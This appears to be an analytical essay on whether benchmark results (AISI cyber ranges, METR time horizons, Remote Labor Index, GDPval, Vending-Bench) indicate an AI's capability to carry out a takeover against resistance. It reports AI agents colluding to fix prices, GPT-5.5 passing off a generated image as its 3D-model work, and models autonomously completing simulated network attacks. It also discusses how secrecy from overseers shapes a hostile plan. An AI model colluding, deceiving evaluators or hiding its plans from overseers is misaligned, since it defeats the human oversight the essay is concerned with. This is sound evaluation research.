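Vending-Bench, by the company Andon Labs, tests whether an AI agent can run a simulated vending-machine business for months. Its second version, released in 2025, includes suppliers that may overcharge the agent or send something other than what it ordered. The score is the money the agent has left after a simulated year.

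A dishonest supplier is a real but limited opponent. Software simulates the supplier, and an agent that compares prices can usually switch to another one. Nobody follows the agent to its next supplier or tries to shut down its business.

Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version of Vending-Bench, comes closer to a contest because several AI models run vending machines in the same place and can undercut one another's prices, exchange emails and trade. These rivals adapt, but they are AI models rather than experienced shopkeepers, and an agent's earnings depend on which rivals it faces.

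Competing agents can also start to cooperate. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had persuaded its competitors to fix prices, so high earnings in the Arena may come from cooperation as well as from beating the others. The same ambiguity would arise if defenders relied on AI systems to watch other AI systems. A test that assumes the two sides stay opposed cannot measure how likely one side is to recruit the other.

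### Cyber time horizons

Computer security offers the most direct evidence about hostile work by current general-purpose models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) calculates time horizons for security tasks much as METR does for software. AISI has timed experts on over a third of its tasks and uses expert estimates for the rest, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). It focuses on the 80 per cent horizon and limits each model to 2.5 million tokens, or fragments of text, per task.

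Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80 per cent horizon of 16 minutes under these conditions. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had lowered that estimate to 4.7 months. The later estimate ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months depending on which model was left out.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted. In every run, Mythos Preview solved all six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six in every run, and it always solved the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. Without that limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

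Each of these tasks is a self-contained system with weaknesses to find and exploit. The horizon measures skills an attacker needs, but nobody in the tasks notices or responds to the attack.

### Simulated networks

AISI also tests models on network ranges, which are simulated company networks where an agent has to complete an attack with many connected steps. The first, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes a second range, with a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Across seven models, performance on both ranges kept rising as each model could use more computing.

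AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports the first complete solution of The Last Ones. A newer version of that model did better in May. In December 2026, AISI announced results on a harder range in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*.

| Range | Month in 2026 | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
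| The Last Ones | May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run |

GPT-5.5 succeeded in three of ten attempts, fewer than its time horizon suggests. It almost always solved the longest tasks in AISI's short suite, so its 80 per cent horizon was probably at least 12 hours. On METR's average curve, a system with a 12-hour horizon at 80 per cent should complete a 20-hour task about 72 per cent of the time, which leaves less than a 1 per cent chance of three or fewer successes in ten attempts. The 20-hour figure is an estimate, and software and security may have different curves. Still, connecting many steps across a network seems to have been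 harder for GPT-5.5 than its results on separate tasks suggested, even with no one opposing it.

In April, AISI warned that its ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools and did not penalize a model for setting off alerts. The model also began with access to the network. AISI repeated the warning about defenders, tools and alerts in July. The ranges of that period therefore tested long attacks without opposition. They also let models retry without penalty, which can make an unlikely success probable.

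Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and AISI did not plant a route through it. The two Astra models had to find their own, without human help. This is a major advance on the spring's results, and it rules out the explanation that models succeed only when a test's designer has left them a path. AISI disabled the models' safeguards against cyber misuse, so the result measures their capability rather than how the public versions would behave.

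Results against stronger controls are evidence about opposition only to the extent that the controls react to the attacker. A locked door makes a burglary harder, but a guard who hears the lock break can call for help and move the valuables. Small chances of detection add up over a long attack. Suppose a model completes a 32-step attack 60 per cent of the time when nobody is watching, and that defenders' chance of stopping it is the same at every step.

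| Chance of being stopped at each step | Overall success |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 2% | 31% |
| 5% | 12% |
| 10% | 2% |

Some steps in a real attack are easier to detect than others, and a capable attacker would act more quietly if alerts had consequences. The numbers show only that a range without defenders omits a factor large enough to decide the result.

*A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness* (2026) tested attackers in a simulated company network with five active, coordinated AI defenders, which used the strongest published automated defence for that network. Language models working alone struggled to keep a long operation going against them. But these models came from open families such as Qwen3 and Llama, had from 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and were far weaker than the models that solved Zero Energy. The study also did not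 test attackers against an experienced human security team.

Better AI may also help defenders. AISI points out that security teams already find more software flaws with recent models. If attackers and defenders improve equally, cyber time horizons could double several times without changing an attacker's odds of success. Attackers could also gain a temporary advantage, because an organization may take months to fix flaws that a model finds in hours.

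### Could ratings replace time horizons?

An Elo rating could serve as the equivalent of a time horizon for contests, measuring the strength of opponent that a system beats half the time instead of the length of task it completes half the time. The rating would be relevant to hostile plans only if the opponents resembled the people who would resist such a plan, and so far they mostly have not.

| Test | AI system | Human opponents? | Skilled? | Able to adapt? |
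|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on KataGo | Purpose-built Go program | No | Superhuman on average | No, frozen during each attack |
| Libratus | Purpose-built poker program | Yes | Top professionals | Yes |
| Cicero | Purpose-built Diplomacy program | Yes | Mixed | Yes |
| Avalon | GPT-5.1 | No | Copies of the same model | Yes, in games with memory |
| CONSCIENTIA | Qwen3-4B | No | Low | Yes, between rounds |
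| Vending-Bench Arena | Several general models | No | Varies by model | Yes |
| AISI's ranges up to July 2026 | Leading general models | None | No defenders | No defenders |
| Network with five defenders | Open models | No | Strong automated defence | Yes, during an attack |

No test in the table sets a leading general-purpose model against skilled people who are free to adapt. AISI could fill part of this gap by having professional security teams defend its ranges. It could rate each team on its record against human attackers, then use a model's results against several teams to place the model on the same scale.

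The rating would still depend on the pool. Adding 100 points to everyone's rating changes none of Elo's predictions, so we can't interpret a rating of 2,000 without knowing who else has been rated. A model could gain points by beating many teams that share a blind spot. If it beat every available team, its rating would have no upper limit, much as the most capable models exceeded the range that METR's suite can measure.

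A single number also fails to describe strength when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. One adversary wins 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, which would put it about 600 Elo points higher. KataGo is far stronger than any amateur, so the adversary should beat amateurs easily. But it loses to them, and no three ratings can reproduce all of these results.

Fixed rules are a more serious limitation. A rating applies to a particular starting position and time limit, and these can matter a lot. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo with a head start of two stones. The *Yangcheng Evening News* report *South Korean Go Player Shin Jin-seo Defeats KataGo* (2026) puts the head start at about 17 points. Shin had five hours per game plus 30 seconds per move after that, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during Shin's turns.

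Shin lost the first game badly and then changed tactics. In the second, Shin chose an opening that settled much of the board early, avoided risky fights and won by four and a half points. Shin also won the deciding game, by eleven and a half points, according to *World No. 1 Comes from Behind to Beat KataGo* in the *Hong Kong Economic Journal*.

KataGo was almost certainly still the stronger player, but Shin could win by protecting an early lead and keeping the game simple. Governments and companies would also begin far ahead of a hostile AI system, with more people, money and legal authority. A rating based on even contests would leave out that lead. But Shin, the best human player, needed two extra stones and a slower clock to win two games out of three. Defenders also can't protect a lead if they don't know that a contest has started.

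A precise rating also requires many contests. If a model won 10 of 20 exercises against equally rated security teams, its true rating could be about 150 points higher or lower than theirs. An exercise with human defenders might last for days, so running the 1,000 needed to cut the uncertainty to 20 points would be impractical.

Testers could learn more from a few exercises by letting the opponents prepare. Tseng and colleagues consider a Go program more robust if an attacker needs more computing to learn to beat it. Testers could similarly measure how long a skilled team needs with a copy of a general AI agent before the team can beat the agent half the time. One team might get a day with the copy and another a month. If the agent won nine exercises in ten against unprepared teams but only one in ten against teams with a month's practice, its average win rate would hide a weakness that defenders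 could exploit. A separate exercise could give the agent the same time to study the defenders' software and routines.

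## Do measures based on paid work come closer?

METR's suite has no opponents, no customers and almost no work outside software. Several benchmarks fill the last two gaps with jobs that someone paid for or that professionals do for a living. Most of them also rely on people to judge whether the result is good enough.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) measures how often an AI agent completes a freelance project to a standard a client would accept. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, built it mostly from past work they bought from freelancers on Upwork. They collected 550 projects and kept 240. Each consists of a brief, the files needed for the job and the work the professional delivered. In one, the client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and in another, a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company.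 The projects took the professionals a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9, and their median price was $200.

The agent receives the brief and the files and works alone. Three evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a "reasonable client" would accept it. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which most evaluators judge the AI's work to be at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues chose holistic grading after trying detailed checklists, because a design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish.

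In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5 per cent, or six projects. Many failures were basic. About 18 per cent of the AI deliverables had corrupted files, and 36 per cent were incomplete (for example, a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes).

The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4 per cent of the time, but this is weak evidence of reliability because nearly all the deliverables failed. Evaluators who each accepted a random 3 per cent of deliverables would agree about as often. The researchers also rechecked every success, which is a better safeguard.

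By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the best score, 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives no confidence intervals, but with about 240 projects the margin of error on Fable 5's score is nearly 5 points either way. The gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 is five projects, which could easily be due to chance.

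An earlier figure of 16.1 per cent for Fable 5 covered only 218 projects, because US export controls had interrupted the test. *AI Workers Ranked* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan, reports that the score would still have been 14.6 per cent if the model had failed all the remaining projects.

Better models account for only part of the rise since 2025. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the software the work required. The newest agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticize their drafts. Fable 5 could also spend $150 on each project, three times as much as the others.

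### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of occupations, with 44 drawn from the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a prospective client. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average.

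Graders from the same occupation see the request and rank two or more unlabelled deliverables, which takes more than an hour per comparison. The headline score is the percentage of comparisons, on a subset of 220 tasks, in which the AI's work beats or ties with the human's. The graders could sometimes guess which work was the AI's, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest in the 2025 study, at 47.6 per cent. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 80.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7.

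Work that loses a comparison on GDPval can still be usable. When other experts reviewed the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged its work acceptable but weaker. They rated 29 per cent of the losing deliverables bad or catastrophic. The catastrophic category, which covers errors such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud, made up about 3 per cent of the losing deliverables. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39 per cent, so roughly 18 per cent of all its deliverables were unfit for use, including about 2 per cent that were catastrophic.

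Newer models do not always do better on this kind of work. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, runs its own version of GDPval with Elo ratings. GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the older model's work should win about 56 per cent of head-to-head comparisons. Yet Astra gained about 90 points on the company's test of multi-week projects with thousands of source files. On the GDPval tasks, Astra took about half as many turns as Sol, so it may have stopped too early.

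### SWE-Lancer

SWE-Lancer, also from OpenAI, scores a model by the total price of the software jobs it gets right. It contains more than 1,400 jobs from Upwork, worth over $1 million in total, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). In some jobs the model writes code, for anything from a small repair to a new feature worth $32,000. In others it acts as a manager and chooses between competing technical proposals.

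In the first results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded at 26.2 per cent of the coding jobs and 44.9 per cent of the management jobs, for notional earnings of $403,000. That model dates from 2024, so these figures are out of date.

Although SWE-Lancer's tasks have prices, the code is graded by automated tests rather than by clients. Experienced engineers checked the tests three times, but SWE-Lancer still shares a weakness with other benchmarks, which is that code can pass the tests and be unfit to merge. The management score is also hard to interpret, because a model succeeds if it picks the proposal that the original manager picked, and a random choice between four proposals would be right a quarter of the time.

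### One model, 85 per cent and 6 per cent

GPT-5.5 matches or beats professionals on 85 per cent of GDPval comparisons but on only 6 per cent of RLI projects. RLI projects take people longer (about 29 hours rather than seven), but that explains little of the gap. On METR's average curve, a system that succeeds at 85 per cent of seven-hour tasks should succeed at about 62 per cent of 29-hour tasks.

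Brand and Burnham compared both benchmarks with a third, APEX-Agents, in February 2026:

| | APEX-Agents | GDPval | RLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human time | 2 hours | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Type of work | Banking, consulting and corporate law | Mostly research and writing | Mostly design, video, audio and 3D models |
| Source of the tasks | Professionals wrote them, then revised them to be harder for AI | Professionals wrote them | Real freelance projects |
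| Information supplied | Relevant files mixed with irrelevant ones | Only what the task needs | Only what the task needs |
| Best score in February 2026 | 30% | 74% | 4% |

The benchmark with the shortest tasks did not have the highest score. The type of work probably affects scores most. RLI includes only projects that evaluators can judge by looking or listening in a web browser, so it leaves out work such as back-end programming and contains a lot of multimedia. Current AI models are much better at producing text and spreadsheets than at checking whether a 3D model or an animation looks right.

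How a benchmark is built also affects its scores. If tasks are revised until models fail them, scores will start low, however ordinary the original work was. The 85 and 6 per cent figures are success rates on particular mixes of jobs and would change with a different mix, so neither estimates how much paid work AI can do.

### What workers' ratings show about task length

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies and has the broadest mix of jobs. Its tasks came from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. The researchers used GPT-4 to select tasks on which a language model could save at least 10 per cent of the time. They then divided 12,078 examples of more than 6,000 tasks among 41 models. People with experience of the work gave more than 60,000 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9.

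A rating of 7 means a manager could use the answer without changes, 8 means it matches an average worker's, and 9 means it is better than an average worker's. Across all the models, 60 per cent of answers scored at least 7, about 50 per cent scored at least 8, and 27 per cent scored 9.

In the workers' ratings, success hardly depended on how long the task takes people. The odds of failure rise by only about a third when a task is ten times longer, while on METR's average curve they become about seven times as high. The next table shows how much this difference matters for a time horizon.

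| | METR's average curve | Workers' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| A 60% success rate, after tasks become ten times longer | 17% | 53% |
| Length of the 50% horizon compared with the 80% horizon | 5 times | More than 100,000 times |
| Growth in the horizon when success rises from 60% to 70% | 1.7 times | About 43 times |

When a model's success rate barely falls as tasks get longer, its time horizon is almost meaningless, because a small improvement in success lengthens the horizon enormously. From spring 2024 to autumn 2025, the best models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from 60 per cent to just over 70. That is equivalent to the time horizon doubling every 2.7 months, faster than METR's newest figure, or to the failure rate halving every two to three years. Mertens and colleagues prefer to describe progress by the failure rate, and project success rates of 88 to 97 per cent by 2030 if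 progress continues at the same pace, which they consider an optimistic assumption.

Mertens and colleagues also looked for reasons why their curve is so much flatter than METR's. Errors in the reported task lengths would flatten it, but the typical error would have to be more than fivefold to explain the whole difference. Leaving the shortest tasks out of METR's data hardly changed its slope. They think the more likely reason is that METR's tasks are technical and have definite answers, while their own tasks cover many kinds of work.

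Their own results cast some doubt on this. For computer and mathematical occupations, the slope was almost the same as for the whole sample. The format of the test may matter more than the field. Each task came with all the necessary information in the text, and the models had to answer in no more than 700 words. Someone who takes a week to write a report may spend much of that time finding the facts and consulting colleagues. If the prompt already contains the facts, there may be only an hour of writing left to do.

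Rating errors could also flatten the curve. Suppose the true success rate is 90 per cent on short tasks and 30 per cent on long ones, but raters give the wrong verdict a fifth of the time. The measured rates would then be 74 and 38 per cent, and the gap would shrink from 60 percentage points to 36. Mertens and colleagues doubt that such noise affected their results much.

Other evidence on how task length affects success is mixed. On RLI, the Center for AI Safety found that success stays flat or rises slightly as human time increases, and concluded that time horizons do not work for this benchmark. Models still fail at some jobs that professionals do quickly, such as transcribing music, but they finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. However, GPT-5.5 completed only about 15 projects, too few to show much of a trend. On GDPval, by contrast, models did best on tasks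 under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones.

Nguyen and Fithian cite the worker study as a challenge to the use of time horizons outside software. The study also gives a reason not to extend any such curve to a takeover. If its curve held for a 2,000-hour task, the best models of autumn 2025 would have had about a 50 per cent chance of completing one. But a 700-word answer cannot plausibly replace a year of work. The curve gives this result because the researchers had already done the part of each task that makes long work hard.

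### Price as a measure of difficulty

On SWE-Lancer, OpenAI found no correlation between the price of a job and a model's chance of success. Price might have been a better guide to difficulty than hours, since people usually pay more for work that few others can do. Kwa, who reports the result in the note for METR, had expected price to be a decent substitute for an engineer's hours and does not know why it wasn't.

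One possible reason is that price depends on the buyer as well as the work. A shop whose checkout page has stopped working may pay a lot for a one-line repair. Price also reflects how scarce a skill is among people, and a scarce skill may be no harder for an AI system than a common one.

Wages differ too much between labour markets for price to be comparable across benchmarks. The average RLI project works out at about $22 an hour, and the 220 GDPval tasks at about $54. Brand and Burnham note that two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's time can cost more than an RLI project. GDPval's prices also depend on its time estimates, because Patwardhan and colleagues calculated them by multiplying the estimated hours by the median wage for the occupation.

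Scores in dollars also depend heavily on a few expensive jobs. One $10,000 project on RLI counts as much as fifty at the median price. Manus completed 2.5 per cent of the projects in the first round but earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 completed the same number of projects, yet Sonnet earned $1,280 and Grok $858.

Like human time, price does not account for the strength of the opposition to a hostile plan. Two break-ins might be worth the same to a thief even if one building is empty and the other has guards.

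### Clients and opponents

Paid work comes closer than METR's suite to an adversarial, open-world plan in some respects. It covers many more skills, and success depends on human judgement instead of a fixed set of tests. But the client wants the project to succeed. On RLI and GDPval, someone has written down what is needed and gathered the files, and nobody is deliberately hiding anything from the worker.

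The benchmarks also leave out the parts of commercial life in which people's interests conflict. An RLI project starts after the freelancer has won the job and ends before the client can ask for changes or dispute the bill. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that involve dealing with a client, working in a team or waiting a long time for results. Their exclusions include search-engine optimization, in which businesses compete for the same places in search results. GDPval leaves out communication between people, and METR's suite has no tasks that require a conversation with a person.

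Even a small reduction in the client's help makes a difference. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's instructions to 42 per cent of their length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the context. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested newer models on their own organization's work, such as graphic design and planning research. The models had to gather the context themselves, and the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the grading criteria on average. Models can evidently find a good deal of information in a workplace where nobody is trying to stop them.

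#### The cost of a failed job

Patwardhan and colleagues calculate how much time a professional would save by letting a model try a task first and redoing the work if the result is not good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) · H

GPT-5 worked for about 4 minutes on a task that takes a professional 404 minutes, and reviewing its work took 109 minutes. Its win rate was 39 per cent. If the professional does the task whenever the model fails, the expected time is about 360 minutes, a saving of 11 per cent. A model that fails most of the time can still be worth using, because a failure adds little more than the review time to the job.

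The formula has no term for the harm a bad result might do, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. This may be a reasonable simplification in an office, but in a secret plan one careless document could ruin the planner. An agent that occasionally produced such a document could still score very well on GDPval.

#### What high and low scores would mean

A very high score on RLI would be evidence that an AI system could produce much of the material a hostile plan might need, including convincing documents, videos and websites. It would also suggest that the system could earn money to pay for computing or human help. But Brand and Burnham argue that even a near-perfect score would not mean AI could replace a whole profession, because RLI's tasks are so self-contained. Such a score would be even weaker evidence that a system could carry out a plan against resistance.

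A low RLI score offers little reassurance that a model couldn't carry out a hostile plan. GPT-5.5 fails 94 per cent of RLI projects, yet it completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. Many RLI failures come from poor animation or clumsy 3D models, and a planner with those weaknesses would choose a plan that doesn't require those skills. Some failures matter more because they involve abilities that almost any hostile plan requires, such as noticing one's own mistakes. According to Mazeika and colleagues, many agents could not check and correct their work, especially when this meant looking at or interacting with what they had made.

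RLI also contains one accidental test of deception. A client wanted images of a redesigned bathroom based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that was not based on it. Someone who looked only at the picture might have accepted the work, but the fraud was obvious to an evaluator who opened the 3D file.

AI evaluators seem to be worse than people at such checks. The Center for AI Safety adjusted an automated judge until its overall acceptance rate matched that of human evaluators on earlier models. The judge then accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.3 per cent. Most of the excess may be poor but honest work, so the gap does not measure how often the model deceives. But a company that relied on such a judge would accept nearly three times as much work as it should, and the error appeared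 only when the models improved.

Paid work could test this more directly if the benchmarks included jobs with a professional on the other side. The competing businesses in Vending-Bench are simulated, but researchers could hire experienced negotiators to represent a buyer, and have AI agents and human professionals take turns as the seller under identical conditions. The difference between the prices they obtained would give a dollar measure of skill against an opponent. A negotiator who saw through a bluff could also use that knowledge for the rest of the negotiation, so a mistake would weaken the agent's position as well as lose it time.

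## Can software horizons still support conclusions about takeover capability?

No published test has measured how well a leading AI system carries out a long plan against skilled people who are free to adapt, so anyone judging takeover capability today has to infer it from other tests. People who use software horizons for this infer either that a system with a long horizon could carry out an adversarial, open-world plan, or that a system with a short horizon could not.

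Either inference can fail while the other holds. Someone who can swim ten kilometres in a pool may be unable to swim the English Channel because of its cold water, tides and ships. Someone who can't swim even one length certainly can't swim the Channel, but might cross it by boat.

Bayes' rule shows what each inference requires. Call a system capable if it could carry out the plan. Finding that a system has a long horizon multiplies the odds that it is capable by

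P(long horizon | capable) / P(long horizon | not capable)

Finding that it has a short horizon multiplies the odds by the matching ratio for short horizons. The percentages in this table are invented.

| Situation | Capable systems with long horizons | Other systems with long horizons | Effect of a long horizon on the odds | Effect of a short horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One general ability decides both | 95% | 5% | × 19 | ÷ 19 |
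| The plan needs software skill and much else | 95% | 50% | × 1.9 | ÷ 10 |
| The plan can largely avoid software | 60% | 50% | × 1.2 | ÷ 1.25 |

If the second row is true, a short software horizon is reassuring, but a long one is only weak evidence of danger. People who think software horizons carry over to takeover capability need something like the first row to be true. A developer who cites poor test results as a sign of safety needs at least the second row to be true.

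### Why scores on different tests rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which suggests a general ability behind them all. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Naam used to estimate METR horizons, depends on this pattern. Its makers start with a grid of models and benchmarks, with many gaps because few models have taken every test, and fit the formula

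score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's curve, C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. The number α_b sets how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones.

Suppose an old model scores 90 per cent on an easy test and 50 per cent on a medium one, while a new model scores 90 per cent on the medium test and 50 per cent on a hard one. The medium test is enough to link the two models. If α is 1 throughout, the new model is 2.2 points stronger. The formula predicts that the new model would score 99 per cent on the easy test and the old model 10 per cent on the hard one.

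If different abilities were mostly unrelated, one number per model would fit such a grid badly. Some abilities would also plausibly carry over, because debugging a large program and running a spy network both require an agent to keep track of many facts and notice when one contradicts its assumptions.

But newer models are better at nearly everything that developers work on. This alone would make scores on different tasks rise together, so the correlation doesn't show that one score can stand in for another. Comparing results from the same generation of models is more informative, and those results are less consistent. GPT-5.5 matched professionals on most GDPval tasks but failed nearly all the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. GPT-6 Astra did worse than its predecessor on one set of office tasks but better on longer projects.

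The benchmarks are also a narrow sample. The journalist Timothy B. Lee notes in Understanding AI that most of them use well-defined, self-contained tasks with easily verified results. A test of opposed plans would have its own α and D in the formula, and nobody knows either value. If its α were close to zero, capability measured by the other tests would barely predict performance on it. Its D would vary with the opponents, who may be using the same models.

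In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) objects to the whole idea of a capability scale. He argues that no existing measure has equal units, whereas one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. If so, a ten-point rise on an index could be trivial for one purpose and decisive for another.

When a model improves on many unrelated tests at once, its ability to plan against opposition has probably improved at least somewhat too. But we can't infer from this correlation how much that ability has improved, or whether it has reached the level a takeover would need.

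### Working time as a general scale

Richard Ngo's proposal, which inspired METR's measure, was more ambitious than the measure. In 2023 Ngo suggested calling a system a "t-AGI" (AGI is artificial general intelligence) if it outperforms most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts are given time t. A one-minute AGI would have to answer questions about short texts, a one-day AGI would have to negotiate business deals, and a one-month AGI would have to carry out medium-term plans such as founding a company.

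A one-year AGI in Ngo's sense would be alarming because his definition covers most cognitive tasks, and many of the tasks that take experts a year involve outwitting or persuading other people. METR's horizon covers a small subset of cognitive tasks. A system with a 40-hour horizon in software but a far shorter one for operating a desktop computer is not a 40-hour AGI.

Very long horizons are also hard to interpret. In the note for METR, Kwa asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that a system could do a person's job for three years with a manager's usual feedback, or entirely alone. METR's tasks involve no exchanges with people, so Kwa concludes that there is no right answer. The difference matters for a takeover because a system acting against its overseers can't ask them whether its work is on track.

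Cotra suggested in March 2026 that large projects may not require very long horizons. A month-long project is easier to divide than an hour of debugging, and teams nearly always divide projects that take years. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could act as managers, others could complete the pieces, and all could keep records good enough that no single agent needed to hold the whole project in mind.

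Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs the wider picture might itself be a two-month task. Still, the argument weakens both inferences if they depend on a takeover having a fixed length, since a system with a horizon far below 2,000 hours might manage a 2,000-hour plan by dividing it into shorter tasks.

Secrecy makes dividing the work harder, because managers have to write instructions and overseers could find any message or record. Cotra's examples are software projects, where nobody has a reason to hide the records. Human conspirators reduce the risk of discovery by telling each member as little as possible, but members are then unlikely to notice when one part of the plan undermines another. Copies of the same model may need fewer messages, because each can partly predict what the others will do.

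### AI that speeds up AI research

Software skill could also lead to takeover capability indirectly. If AI systems speed up AI research, developers may soon build systems with the abilities today's models lack. A long horizon would then be a warning about a model's successors, even if the model itself could not deceive anyone.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of whether this is happening. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing around 15 employees and examining internal data on benchmark scores, computing, staffing and AI use. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

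The public evidence comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. The figures below are from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025 compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main AECI analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
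| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure with all developers included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. The choice of models also affects how the trend looks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that someone who saw only the public models could conclude that Claude Mythos was a single jump. The unreleased models make a sustained acceleration more likely.

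METR's rough guess is that AI accounts for 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times its earlier level on the main estimate, or about 1.3 times on the estimate with all developers. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI contributed in late 2025.

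Readers can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic exercised its right to redact non-public information. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

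METR took no payment from Anthropic. But Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledges that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member also received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubled pace of progress implies a much larger effect on researchers' work. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the redacted evidence. Models improve through more computing power and better methods, and AI assistance mainly affects the methods. If better methods supplied half of the earlier progress, they must now improve three times as fast for the total to double, or 2.5 times as fast if they supplied two thirds.

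Researchers also need computing for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, the rate at which methods improve depends equally on labour and computing:

rate of improvement ∝ √(labour × computing)

With computing unchanged, tripling the rate therefore takes nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten, because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold gain. The model is crude and people tend to overstate their own gains, but the calculation shows why a twofold acceleration is a bigger change than it sounds.

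In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026), who studies how AI might automate its own development, treats the report's findings as strong evidence that AI will automate AI research soon, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. A twofold gain from extra labour rules out the view that a shortage of computing would block any large speed-up, though the shortage could still become a limit later.

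AI is very probably speeding up research at Anthropic, but the evidence that this would lead to takeover capability is much weaker. The faster progress that METR measured was on well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how this relates to broader ability. Developers could use the extra research effort to train systems for contests such as simulated negotiations, where wins and losses are easy to count. Poker and Stratego programs became very strong through this kind of practice. It would be much harder to simulate how a real government or security team would respond to a plan it had discovered.

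### Checkable work and open-ended work

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly but doubt that the improvement is uniform. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They note that most evaluations of AI's ability to automate its own development use verifiable tasks. In their first test of open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading agents wrote.

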